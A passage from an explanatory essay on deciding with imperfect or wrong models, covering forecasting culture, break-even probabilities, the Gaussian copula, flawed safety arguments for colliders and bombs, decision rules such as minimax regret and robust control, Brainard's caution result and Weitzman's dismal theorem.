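People can also agree on a procedure when they can't agree on a forecast. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups said it would cause terrible wounds. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what they cared about, and they named stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated bullets on each. Nobody could agree on how much weight to give each criterion, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that stopped people better than the old one and injured them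 less. The city council and all other parties accepted it. Dawes adds that only eight bullets were serious candidates, since every other one was no better than some rival on either count and worse on at least one. So the exact weights probably mattered less than the agreement about what to measure.

### Cover, comfort and "model-land"

A forecast can also protect the person who acts on it, because she can say she followed the best available model if the decision goes badly. Direct evidence of this motive is scarce, since few officials would admit to it, but the incentives are clear. Manski cites the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote in 1963 that government statisticians defended their figures more than was reasonable because admitting doubt could cost them funding from Congress.

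Many advisers also believe their clients cannot tolerate ranges. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its scores. Manski looked for evidence that people really need certainty and found little. Surveys suggest that 3% to 7% of people at some point suffer from generalised anxiety disorder, which includes a severe intolerance of uncertainty, and he treats this as an upper limit on how common such intolerance is. That limit seems too low, since people without an anxiety disorder can also dislike ranges, but their dislike is still a poor reason to hide the uncertainty.

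A forecaster named Conerly, quoted by Mark Buchanan in writing about Manski's work, has a more respectable reason for refusing to give ranges. He doesn't think he can calculate error margins for his predictions, and he believes invented ones would mislead. Instead, he describes in words what he doesn't know and why. This is more honest than a made-up range, but it doesn't justify giving a single number with no explanation of its uncertainty.

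Modellers are tempted to treat what happens inside a model as though it had happened in the world. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, use "model-land" to mean a place where people test simulations only against other simulations. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, many central banks used economic models that had no financial sector, so the models could not simulate a banking collapse.

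Running a model many times helps with errors in its starting conditions. Weather forecasters can't measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow quickly, so they run their model from many slightly different starting points and look at the spread. Thompson and Smith argue that a small error in the equations can grow in the same way, which they call the hawkmoth effect. If every run uses the same wrong equations, the spread of results is no guide to the real odds. Thompson and Smith add that an imperfect model may still give useful forecasts for quite a long time.

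Forecasters can learn how long a model's forecasts stay useful only by checking them against what happened. Thompson and Smith call a task "weather-like" if the same model makes hundreds of forecasts that people can check this way, and "climate-like" if the answer arrives too late or only once. For climate-like tasks, they recommend that experts state how far they trust the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. For global temperature in 2100, it gave a range that contained 90% of its models' results, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. This raised the estimated chance of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about 33%.

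Dawes's results are a reason to be careful about the correction, because it rests on the sort of overall expert judgement that did badly in his studies. Nobody will be able to check it until the end of the century. But presenting the 90% without the correction would also have been a judgement, since it would have assumed that the models had no structural error, which hardly anyone believes.

Thompson and Smith save their harshest criticism for using a misleading forecast because it is the best available, which they call "a nonsense". A modern weather model can produce a detailed forecast for this day next year, but that forecast contains less information than the record of past temperatures for the date. They advise a network of aid charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money. For a heatwave in Pakistan, they could tell the charities that a forecast several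 days ahead was reliable enough to act on. For some other hazards they expect to say that the forecast is no help, so that the charities can decide on other grounds.

### Good forecasts that officials ignore

Officials often reject accurate models, which suggests that they don't choose models mainly for accuracy. Dawes knew of a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis that had outperformed every clinician tested against it. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula but dropped it because it made obvious errors. The clinicians made more errors, though presumably less obvious ones. In another case, a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for a university's admissions committee. The dean dismissed the formula, saying "Twice nothing is nothing."

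In 1970 Dawes proposed a points system for sharing out cuts to fellowships at the University of Oregon. He was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised it could not defend cuts based on intuition. Much as Porter's history would suggest, the committee was persuaded by the need to justify its decisions publicly, after the argument from accuracy had failed.

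These are anecdotes from an advocate of formulas, but governments have behaved similarly. Britain's first Covid lockdown came weeks after its modellers had concluded that hospitals would be overwhelmed. US intelligence agencies and the British government set up internal forecasting markets and later closed them. The closures are weaker evidence, because a market may produce good forecasts about questions that no minister is asking.

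### Which reasons justify a wrong model?

One way to sort the reasons is to ask whether an arbitrary number would do just as well. An official who wants protection from blame, or a client who hates ranges, would accept any figure that looked authoritative. Their motives explain why a model is used but give no reason to believe it.

The need for a shared number justifies having a convention, but not being confident in the number or withholding the range of possible values from the people who vote on it. Arrow's general may have wanted only a common assumption to plan around from his worthless weather forecasts.

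A stronger justification for using these models is that others need to be able to check an agency's reasons. That requires an explicit model, whose assumptions critics can find and attack. This openness can be worth some loss of accuracy, provided that someone, such as a court or a legislature, can make the agency change a bad assumption.

A model's predictions should be trusted only if it has a record of predicting better than the alternatives, and building that record requires many similar decisions with known results. Governments facing a new kind of catastrophe have no such record. They can still have good reason to write their model down and publish it, but they need another argument for acting on its output.

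## When can a wrong model still guide a good decision?

A model with no record of success can still be good enough for a particular job. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues that people should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, because most models contain assumptions that their builders know to be false. She also thinks it is risky to say that good results have "confirmed" a model, since people may then trust it on other questions where its simplifications matter.

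On her stricter definition, a model is adequate for a purpose if certain people, using it in a certain way and setting, are very likely to achieve that purpose. Her example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will rise above a danger level at particular places in the next 48 hours. The same model might fail in a different climate, or if other people used it differently. Climate scientists already judge their models somewhat like this. They gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a conference abstract.

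When someone is choosing between options, an error in their model is harmless as long as it does not change how the options rank. If a buyer's model overvalues every house by £50,000, she can still use it to find the best house for the money, but she should not use it to decide how much to bid.

### How far off can an estimate be?

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and is certain to prevent a loss of 100. On average it pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 2%. This is the break-even probability, the probability of harm at which acting and not acting are equally good:

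break-even probability = cost of the safeguard ÷ loss it prevents

The buyer only needs to know whether the probability of the loss is above or below 2%. An estimate of 10% can be five times too high before the choice changes, while an estimate of 3% can be only one and a half times too high. So a rough estimate of 10% may be a safer basis for the decision than a careful estimate of 3%.

The 2% break-even probability is itself an estimate. If the safeguard works only half the time, the break-even probability rises to 4%, and an estimate of 3% no longer justifies buying it. If the loss would be 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability falls to 0.2%, and the safeguard is worth buying unless the 3% estimate is more than fifteen times too high.

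*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on. They could not have said whether the chance of disaster was 5% or 30%. Either figure would have justified a delay, because a delay would have done far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew.

In *A Simple Model to Elucidate the Utility of Weather Forecasting*, a study for the US Air Force, Rapp (1971) calculated how much a forecast's errors matter in a repeated decision. Rapp imagined a commander in Vietnam who must decide each day whether to send planes against a target the next day. The attack succeeds only in good weather, which comes on 36% of days. The commander can send planes every day until one mission succeeds, or send them only when the forecast is good.

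| Forecasts the commander follows | Share correct | Average days to success | Average missions flown | Worth following if a day's delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (planes go every day) | – | 2.78 | 2.78 | – |
| Estimated skill of forecasters in the region | 91% | 2.94 | 1.20 | about 10 missions |
| Twice as many mistakes | 82% | 3.12 | 1.44 | about 4 missions |
| The less skilled forecaster, calling more doubtful days bad | 85% | 3.45 | 1.28 | about 2 missions |

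Even with twice as many mistakes, the forecasts roughly halve the number of missions and add only about a third of a day. They stop being useful when the target is so urgent that the commander should keep trying whatever the forecast.

The forecasts that are 85% correct are worse for most commanders than those that are 82% correct. The cautious forecaster raises his score by predicting bad weather more often, but he also misses more good days. By Rapp's figures, once a day's delay costs more than about half a mission, the commander is better off with the less accurate forecasts. (Rapp assumed that one day's weather has no bearing on the next day's, which is false, so his own model is also a wrong one.)

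### Why small errors often cost little

An error that does change the choice may still do little damage. If the real chance of the loss is 1.9% and the model gives 3%, the buyer pays 2 for protection worth 1.9 on average, so she wastes 0.1. The waste is small because the two options are almost equally good when the real chance is near the break-even probability.

Large errors, though, can do more harm in one direction than in the other. If the model overstates the risk, the buyer can waste at most the 2 she pays. But if the real chance is 50% and the model gives 1%, she forgoes protection worth 50 to save 2, which leaves her 48 worse off on average. So when a safeguard is cheap, overstating the risk is less dangerous than understating it. The reverse is true when the safeguard is expensive. If it costs 60, overstating the risk can waste up to 60, while understating it can cost her at most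 40.

A wrong forecast can also do little harm when people choose an amount. Suppose a hospital uses 10,000 boxes of gloves a year. Each delivery costs £100, and storing a box for a year costs £2. Larger orders mean fewer deliveries but more storage, and ordering 1,000 boxes at a time is cheapest, at £2,000 a year for deliveries and storage. Now suppose the manager wrongly expects to use 20,000 boxes. The standard formula tells her to order about 1,414 at a time, which raises her costs by only 6%, to about £2,121.

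Her costs rise so little because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. For small errors, the extra cost grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. So it is seldom worth paying much to find the exact optimum. Thompson and Smith go further and argue that decisions are more robust when based on the best estimates of real quantities than on "optimal" values from an imperfect simulation.

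None of this helps where the benefit drops sharply once an error passes some threshold. A bridge that is 2% too weak for its heaviest load can collapse under that load, which loses far more than 2% of the benefit of a sound bridge.

### Small errors that grow

The hawkmoth effect, in which a small error in a model's equations grows into a large error in its forecast, can occur in nonlinear systems, where effects are not proportional to their causes. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate it with an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the density of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold. The model is

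r next week = 4 × r × (1 − r)

In the model, fish numbers almost quadruple in a week when fish are scarce and crash when the pond is nearly full. The pond's real law is slightly different, so the model has a tiny structural error. Starting from the same r, their values for the following week never differ by more than 0.005.

If the pond starts 30% full, the model stays within a third of a percentage point of the truth for four weeks. But by the tenth week, it predicts that the pond is 4% full when it is actually 35% full.

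Calculating probabilities from many runs, as weather forecasters do, does not solve the problem. Frigg and colleagues ran each forecast from 1,024 slightly different starting points and repeated the test 2,048 times. After eight weeks, the model's probabilities agreed with the correct ones in only about a quarter of the tests. In almost half, they were seriously misleading, with high odds for things that did not happen and very low odds for what did.

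After four weeks the probabilities still looked good, so Frigg and colleagues imagined casinos that used them to set odds. The gamblers knew no more than the casinos did. Each gambler bet a tenth of their money on every outcome to which the casino assigned a probability within a certain range. Each casino started with £1 million. Most went bust within a few rounds, and none lasted much beyond 40. An error too small to notice in any one forecast was enough to ruin a casino that relied on the forecasts repeatedly.

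Frigg and colleagues suspect that many nonlinear models share this weakness, and they want anyone who predicts with such a model to show that it does not. They concede that parts of their general argument are plausible but unproven. They also think a model can give insight into how a system works even when its numerical forecasts are poor.

The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that this is mostly an argument by analogy from the pond to the climate, and in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016) they call most of the claims overstated. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, summarise one of Winsberg and Goodwin's main points, which is that a weather forecast starts from today's weather, but a climate projection is meant to show how long-run averages change as greenhouse gases build up, whatever the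 weather is today. Nabergall and his co-authors also deny that the pond reveals any general threat to weather forecasts. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, answer that these criticisms fail.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that both sides accept that structural error can be a real worry in some cases, and that they disagree mainly about how widely it applies. The pond example gives some support to Winsberg and Goodwin, because the model's probabilities begin to resemble the correct ones again after 16 and 32 weeks. A manager could use the false model to estimate the typical stock over a year, but not to decide whether to allow fishing in week eight. However, a model's long-run averages can also be wrong.

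### When people respond to the model

Unlike the fish in the pond, people often know about the model and may change their behaviour because of it. A well-known example is the Gaussian copula, a formula that David Li applied to loan defaults in 2000. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks and rating agencies used versions of it to assess securities backed by mortgages and other loans.

A bank would pool thousands of loans and sell claims on the payments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. The safety of the top layer therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. In its simplest form, the formula gives each borrower a score:

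score = √ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

Both kinds of luck follow a bell curve, and a borrower defaults if his score falls below a cut-off. The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the borrowers' scores are correlated. At 0 they default independently, and at 1 they all share the same luck.

The answer is very sensitive to ρ. Suppose each borrower in a very large pool has a 5% chance of defaulting, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20% of them default. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the chance of a loss from about 0.4% to about 4%, even though each borrower's chance of defaulting is still 5%. An investor who would accept the smaller risk might well refuse the larger one.

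Analysts had to estimate how American mortgage defaults moved together using data from years when house prices had mostly risen. In those years, a family in trouble could usually sell its house or borrow more against it, so one family's default had little to do with another's. Top ratings on mortgage securities attracted investors, and lenders used their money to lend to people they would previously have turned away. The extra lending helped push up house prices and left many more borrowers dependent on prices continuing to rise. When prices fell, these borrowers defaulted together, and top-rated securities lost much of their value.

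So even a good estimate of ρ from 2002 could have been badly wrong by 2007, partly because so many people had relied on estimates like it. In Parker's terms, using the model changed the circumstances in which it had been adequate. Testing the model on older data would not have exposed the problem, because that data came from a market where few people used it.

How much blame the formula deserves is disputed. Its bell curve also understates the chance of extreme losses hitting many borrowers at once, which is a structural error whether or not anyone responds to the formula. Many lenders had reason to make bad loans whatever any formula showed, because they could sell the loans and keep the fees. But the formula helped give the resulting securities a top rating, which made them easier to sell.

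Sometimes a model is published to change people's behaviour, and it can succeed even if that change makes its forecast wrong. The British government acted partly because Report 9 forecast about half a million Covid deaths. That forecast would have served its purpose even if almost nobody had died. A forecaster therefore needs to ask how people will act if they believe the forecast, and whether that will make the danger smaller or larger.

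### When the calculation may be wrong

The larger the possible loss, the lower the break-even probability. If a safeguard costs $2 and would prevent a loss of $2 billion, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above one in a billion. Nobody can measure such a small chance by counting past cases, so it has to come from a theoretical argument, which may contain a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. A safety study can only give P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters for the decision is

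P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a study puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the study, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the study is wrong. The table gives this and other results from the same formula.

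| Probability if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Probability if it is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 99% | 20% | 5% | about 80% |

As the last row shows, the formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone told that disaster is 99% likely should usually assign it a lower probability, for the same reason that someone told it is nearly impossible should assign it a higher one.

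A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the earth from within. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

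Their example of a faulty model is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it reached 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

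Scientists on the American bomb project had already relied on a calculation of this kind with far more at stake. In the early 1940s they asked whether an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air that would spread around the world. They calculated that a burning region would lose energy faster than it produced it, so it would go out. They exploded the first bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. A 1946 Los Alamos report on the question still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

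One success and one failure are too few to estimate an error rate for such calculations. But Castle Bravo showed that the best physicists available, with good theories and strong reasons to be careful, could still leave out something important. That makes it hard to believe that the chance of an error in the earlier calculation was near one in a billion.

A similar question arose before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva opened in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the earth. A study by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put the probability at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. If the argument has even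 a one in a billion chance of being flawed, a decision-maker learns almost nothing from a figure that small, because the chance of a flaw matters far more.

Ord and colleagues started from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that limit would allow a probability of disaster of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within the limit. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider ran.

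P(X|not A) is the weak point here. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it, and in the table, changing this guess alone moves the result from two in a billion to one in 10,000. A flawed argument for safety leaves people with whatever they had reason to believe without it, and the flaw is not itself evidence of danger. Most mistakes in a physics paper would not make black holes any more likely to destroy a planet.

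The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an older collider on Long Island, is a useful test because the argument for its safety had a flaw. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying planets or stars, and had put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this and found no greater danger, putting the risk from such machines below one in a trillion a year. This case suggests that P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, can be very low, but one case cannot settle what the value should be.

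A second, independent argument can also reduce the risk that a flaw matters. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they did not, the same physics suggests that they would keep their electric charge, and the earth would have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays long ago. If they were stable and neutral, those that could destroy the earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, there would be a 1 in a million chance that all three failed. They share some physics, so the real improvement is smaller, but probably still large.

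One objection to the formula is that it could forbid almost anything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove with complete certainty that doing so will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils but less well for new technologies, where people can usually think of a way a disaster could happen but disagree about whether it is plausible.

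Allowing for error does not always make tiny probabilities less important. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a man to whom strangers promise an enormous reward in return for his wallet. Half the strangers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, but he cannot tell them apart, so his estimate for any stranger is equally likely to be either figure. He should use the average in every case, about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶, which means halving his higher estimate but multiplying his lower one by about 5,000.

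For more ordinary risks, the correction usually makes little difference unless there is serious doubt about the argument. Suppose the model behind the earlier safeguard, which had a break-even probability of 2%, has a 50% chance of being badly flawed, and that the chance of the loss is only 0.5% if it is. An estimate of 10% then falls to 5.25%, so the safeguard is still worth buying, but an estimate of 3% falls to 1.75%, which is too low to justify it.

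## Which rules exist for choosing when the model may be wrong?

Correcting an estimate for possible flaws in the model still gives a single probability, which rests partly on a guess about what happens if the model is wrong. Decision theorists have therefore proposed rules for people who don't fully trust their probabilities. These rules can lead to different choices even in a very simple problem.

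Suppose a government has to respond to a possible harm. It can do nothing, or it can adopt moderate or strict regulation.

| Option | Loss if the harm is real | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Moderate regulation | 40 | 10 |
| Strict regulation | 25 | 25 |

The government's best model puts the probability that the harm is real at 10%.

### Averages, worst cases and regret

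The standard rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Moderate regulation has an expected loss of (0.1 × 40) + (0.9 × 10) = 13, and strict regulation has a loss of 25 whatever happens. The government should therefore do nothing under this rule.

This rule assumes the 10% is correct, but doing nothing remains best for any probability up to about 14%. Moderate regulation is best from there to 50%, and strict regulation is best above that.

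A government that doesn't trust the 10% estimate could instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The largest possible losses under the three options are 100, 40 and 25, so it would choose strict regulation, which has the loss of 25. But it would make the same choice if the probability of harm were one in a million, which is hard to defend. The choice also depends on which cases the analyst lists. If somebody adds a case in which strict regulation causes a loss of 120 and the other options cause very little, the government would switch to moderate regulation. Opponents of a policy can usually imagine a disaster that it might cause, so people who adopt this rule may argue about which disasters belong on the list.

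Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest largest regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best one available in the same circumstances. If the harm is real, the best result is a loss of 25, so doing nothing has a regret of 75 and moderate regulation a regret of 15. If the harm is not real, the best result is 0, and strict regulation has a regret of 25. Moderate regulation's largest regret is 15, the lowest of the three, so under this rule the government should choose it.

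Analysts often use regret in computer searches for plans that hold up in many possible futures. Its main weakness is that adding an option that is then rejected can change the choice among the others. Suppose a minister suggests a total ban, which would cost 5 if the harm is real and 60 if it is not. The best result if the harm is real is now 5, so the regret of moderate regulation rises to 35, while the largest regret of strict regulation is still 25. The government rejects the ban because its largest regret is 60, but now chooses strict regulation instead of moderate.

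### Robust control

Engineers have long wanted control systems that keep working when their model of a machine is slightly wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent are best known for bringing their methods, called robust control, into economics, as Backus, Routledge and Zin note in a survey of decision rules. The method gives each option a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = θ × ln E[exp(loss ÷ θ)]

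E is the average under the model's probabilities, and the exponential gives extra weight to large losses. The number θ (theta) represents trust in the model. The score is close to the expected loss when θ is very large and close to the worst-case loss when θ is near zero.

| Rule | Do nothing | Moderate regulation | Strict regulation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 13 | 25 | Do nothing |
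| Worst case | 100 | 40 | 25 | Strict |
| Largest regret | 75 | 15 | 25 | Moderate |
| Robust control, θ = 1000 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 25 | Do nothing |
| Robust control, θ = 20 | 55.1 | 16.0 | 25 | Moderate |
| Robust control, θ = 5 | 88.5 | 28.6 | 25 | Strict |

One way to understand the formula is to imagine an opponent who can change the 10% to hurt the government. He tries to maximize the government's expected loss minus a penalty, which is proportional to θ and grows as he moves further from 10%. At θ = 20, his best move against a government that does nothing is to raise the probability to 94%. The expected loss is then about 94 and the penalty about 39, which gives the score of 55. Against moderate regulation he would raise the probability only to 33%, because he has less to gain. Against strict regulation he can't gain anything.

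The difficulty is choosing θ. With these losses, doing nothing wins if θ is above about 160, and strict regulation wins if it is below about 7. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, acknowledge that users of such methods must decide how to set numbers like θ and how to carry them over from one problem to another. Carrying θ over is risky because its effect depends on the size of the losses. If every loss in the table were ten times as large, θ = 1000 would favour moderate regulation instead of doing nothing.

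A small θ can also describe someone who trusts the model completely but strongly dislikes risk, as the online textbook chapter *Multiplier preferences* points out. So an outsider can't tell from an official's cautious choice whether the official doubts the model or strongly dislikes risk.

In *Risk ambiguity and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent separate two kinds of doubt. Ambiguity is doubt about how much weight each model in a family deserves, and misspecification is doubt about whether any of them is right. Robust control is meant for misspecification, but its imaginary opponent can only change the odds of outcomes that the model already includes. This limit matters for catastrophes. If the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had treated a 15-megaton yield as impossible, robust control would not have accounted for it at any value of θ.

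### Ranges of probability

People who can't defend a single probability can sometimes defend a range. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its highest expected loss across the range. Suppose experts will say only that the chance of harm is between 5% and 20%. At 20% the expected losses are 20, 16 and 25, so under this rule the government should choose moderate regulation. If the range is 0% to 100%, the rule becomes the worst-case rule, and if the range is a single number, it becomes the expected-loss rule.

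The smooth ambiguity rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses all the models instead of only the most alarming one. It penalises options whose results depend heavily on which model is right. Suppose two equally credible models put the chance of harm at 0% and 20%, so the average is still 10%. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0 under the first model and 20 under the second, while moderate regulation has expected losses of 10 and 16. The penalty can be applied, for example, by squaring the expected losses before averaging them, which gives 200 for doing nothing, 178 for moderate regulation and 625 for strict regulation. Moderate regulation is then the best option because it has the lowest average, although the average probability of harm has not changed. Someone still has to choose the size of the penalty and decide how credible each model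 is.

The confidence approach, which Brian Hill developed and Richard Bradley has also defended, ties the range of probabilities to the stakes. People are usually more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one. An expert might think that the chance of harm is 8% to 12%, be more confident that it is 5% to 20%, and be nearly sure that it is 1% to 60%. The narrow range is enough for a minor decision, but when there is more to lose, the decision-maker needs more confidence and so should use a wider range. If the government then judges each option by its highest expected loss within that range, it should do nothing on the narrow range, choose moderate regulation on the middle one, and choose strict regulation on the widest. Joe Roussos, Bradley and Roman Frigg have applied the approach to hurricane insurance, where an insurer has many models that give different estimates of how often storms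 will strike.

Nobody has a formula for how much confidence a given decision needs. But a government could set the required level for a whole class of decisions before anyone knows which option that level will favour. This helps because anyone who can pick the rule after seeing the numbers in the table can get whichever answer they like.

No rule is right for every decision. The argument for minimising expected loss is strongest when a government makes many similar decisions of modest size, because its errors then partly cancel out. For a single decision that could end in catastrophe, the argument for giving extra weight to bad outcomes is stronger, but how much extra is a matter of judgement. The rules often agree, so it helps to try several before arguing about which is correct. For example, an option that leads to greater losses than another, whether or not the harm is real, ranks below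 it under all of the rules above.

### Does doubt call for doing less?

Many people feel that the less they know, the less they should do. As chair of the US Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell compared monetary policy to a medicine of unknown strength and recommended "a somewhat smaller dose", according to the Banque de France. The economist William Brainard had provided the mathematics for this caution in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967).

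Suppose an official wants to raise some quantity by 10. Each unit of her policy raises it by 1 on average, but the effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. She wants to keep the average squared miss as small as possible, so she minds a miss of 4 four times as much as a miss of 2. If m is the average effect and s its standard deviation, her best dose is

dose = target × m ÷ (m² + s²) = 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 8

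Suppose each unit's effect is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. A dose of 10 then produces 5 or 15. She misses her target of 10 by 5 in both cases, so the average squared miss is 25. A dose of 8 produces 4 or 12, so she misses by 6 or 2, and the average squared miss falls to 20. The smaller dose falls short on average, but its result varies less.

This applies only to doubt about the policy's effect. If she knows the effect but is unsure where the quantity stands now, she should still use 10, because a smaller dose would not reduce that doubt. The reasoning also assumes that she dislikes overshooting as much as undershooting. If a sea wall must reach a height of 10 to be of any use, she needs a dose of 20 to be sure of reaching it.

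Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, used Brainard's result to advise central bankers to work out the right policy as if they were certain "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes that Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust. Reinhart's *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* (2003) likewise says that a large body of later work had shown that the result was not a universal prescription.

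The best-known exception is uncertainty about how long inflation lasts. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, Söderström (2002) found that a central bank facing this uncertainty may need to respond more strongly to a shock, to make future inflation less uncertain. Uncertainty about the other parameters in his model still called for a weaker response. Roger Craine reached a similar result with a simpler model in 1979, and *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) lists two later studies that confirmed it.

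A much simpler calculation than Söderström's shows how this can happen. Suppose inflation is 10 points too high. Cutting it by u points this year does u² of damage to the economy, and whatever remains next year also does damage equal to its square. If the remaining inflation is certain not to change, the bank should cut 5 points now and leave 5. Now suppose it is equally likely to halve or to grow by half. Its average size next year is unchanged, but its average square is 25% larger, because the growth adds more damage than the halving removes. The best cut therefore rises to about 5.6 points.

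The uncertain number has the same two values, 0.5 and 1.5, in both examples. In Brainard's example it multiplies the dose, so a smaller dose reduces the risk, but in the inflation example it multiplies the part of the problem that the bank leaves untreated, so a larger dose reduces the risk. An epidemic is more like the inflation example, because infections the government fails to prevent multiply at an uncertain rate. Officials often have both kinds of doubt at once, and must then judge which is larger before they can say whether uncertainty is a reason for restraint.

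### When extreme losses dominate

The worst loss in the government's table is 100, but for some dangers nobody can say how bad the worst case would be. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss ten times rarer. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times rarer instead, the losses would add 1, then 0.1, then 0.01, and the total would approach about 1.1.

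A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of a result falls slowly as the result becomes more extreme. In a bell curve, it falls very fast. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that doubt about a model can produce a fat tail even if the model has none. Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve whose width economists must estimate from limited data. The curve may be wider than their estimate, so they average over the possible widths. The resulting curve has a fat tail, and no finite amount of data removes it.

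Extra money is also worth more to people who have less. Weitzman used a common assumption under which halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. Its value therefore grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Let x measure how far consumption falls, so that the share left is e⁻ˣ. Far out in the tail, the contribution of each possible fall to the expected value of a future dollar is roughly proportional to

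e²ˣ ÷ xᴺ

where N rises with the amount of data and prior knowledge. If N is 10, the contributions shrink until x reaches 5 and then grow forever. More knowledge moves the turning point further out but never gets rid of it. The expected value of a dollar saved for the future is then infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything now to protect it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. (When x is 5, people have 0.7% of today's consumption, so the infinity comes from futures in which almost nothing is left.)

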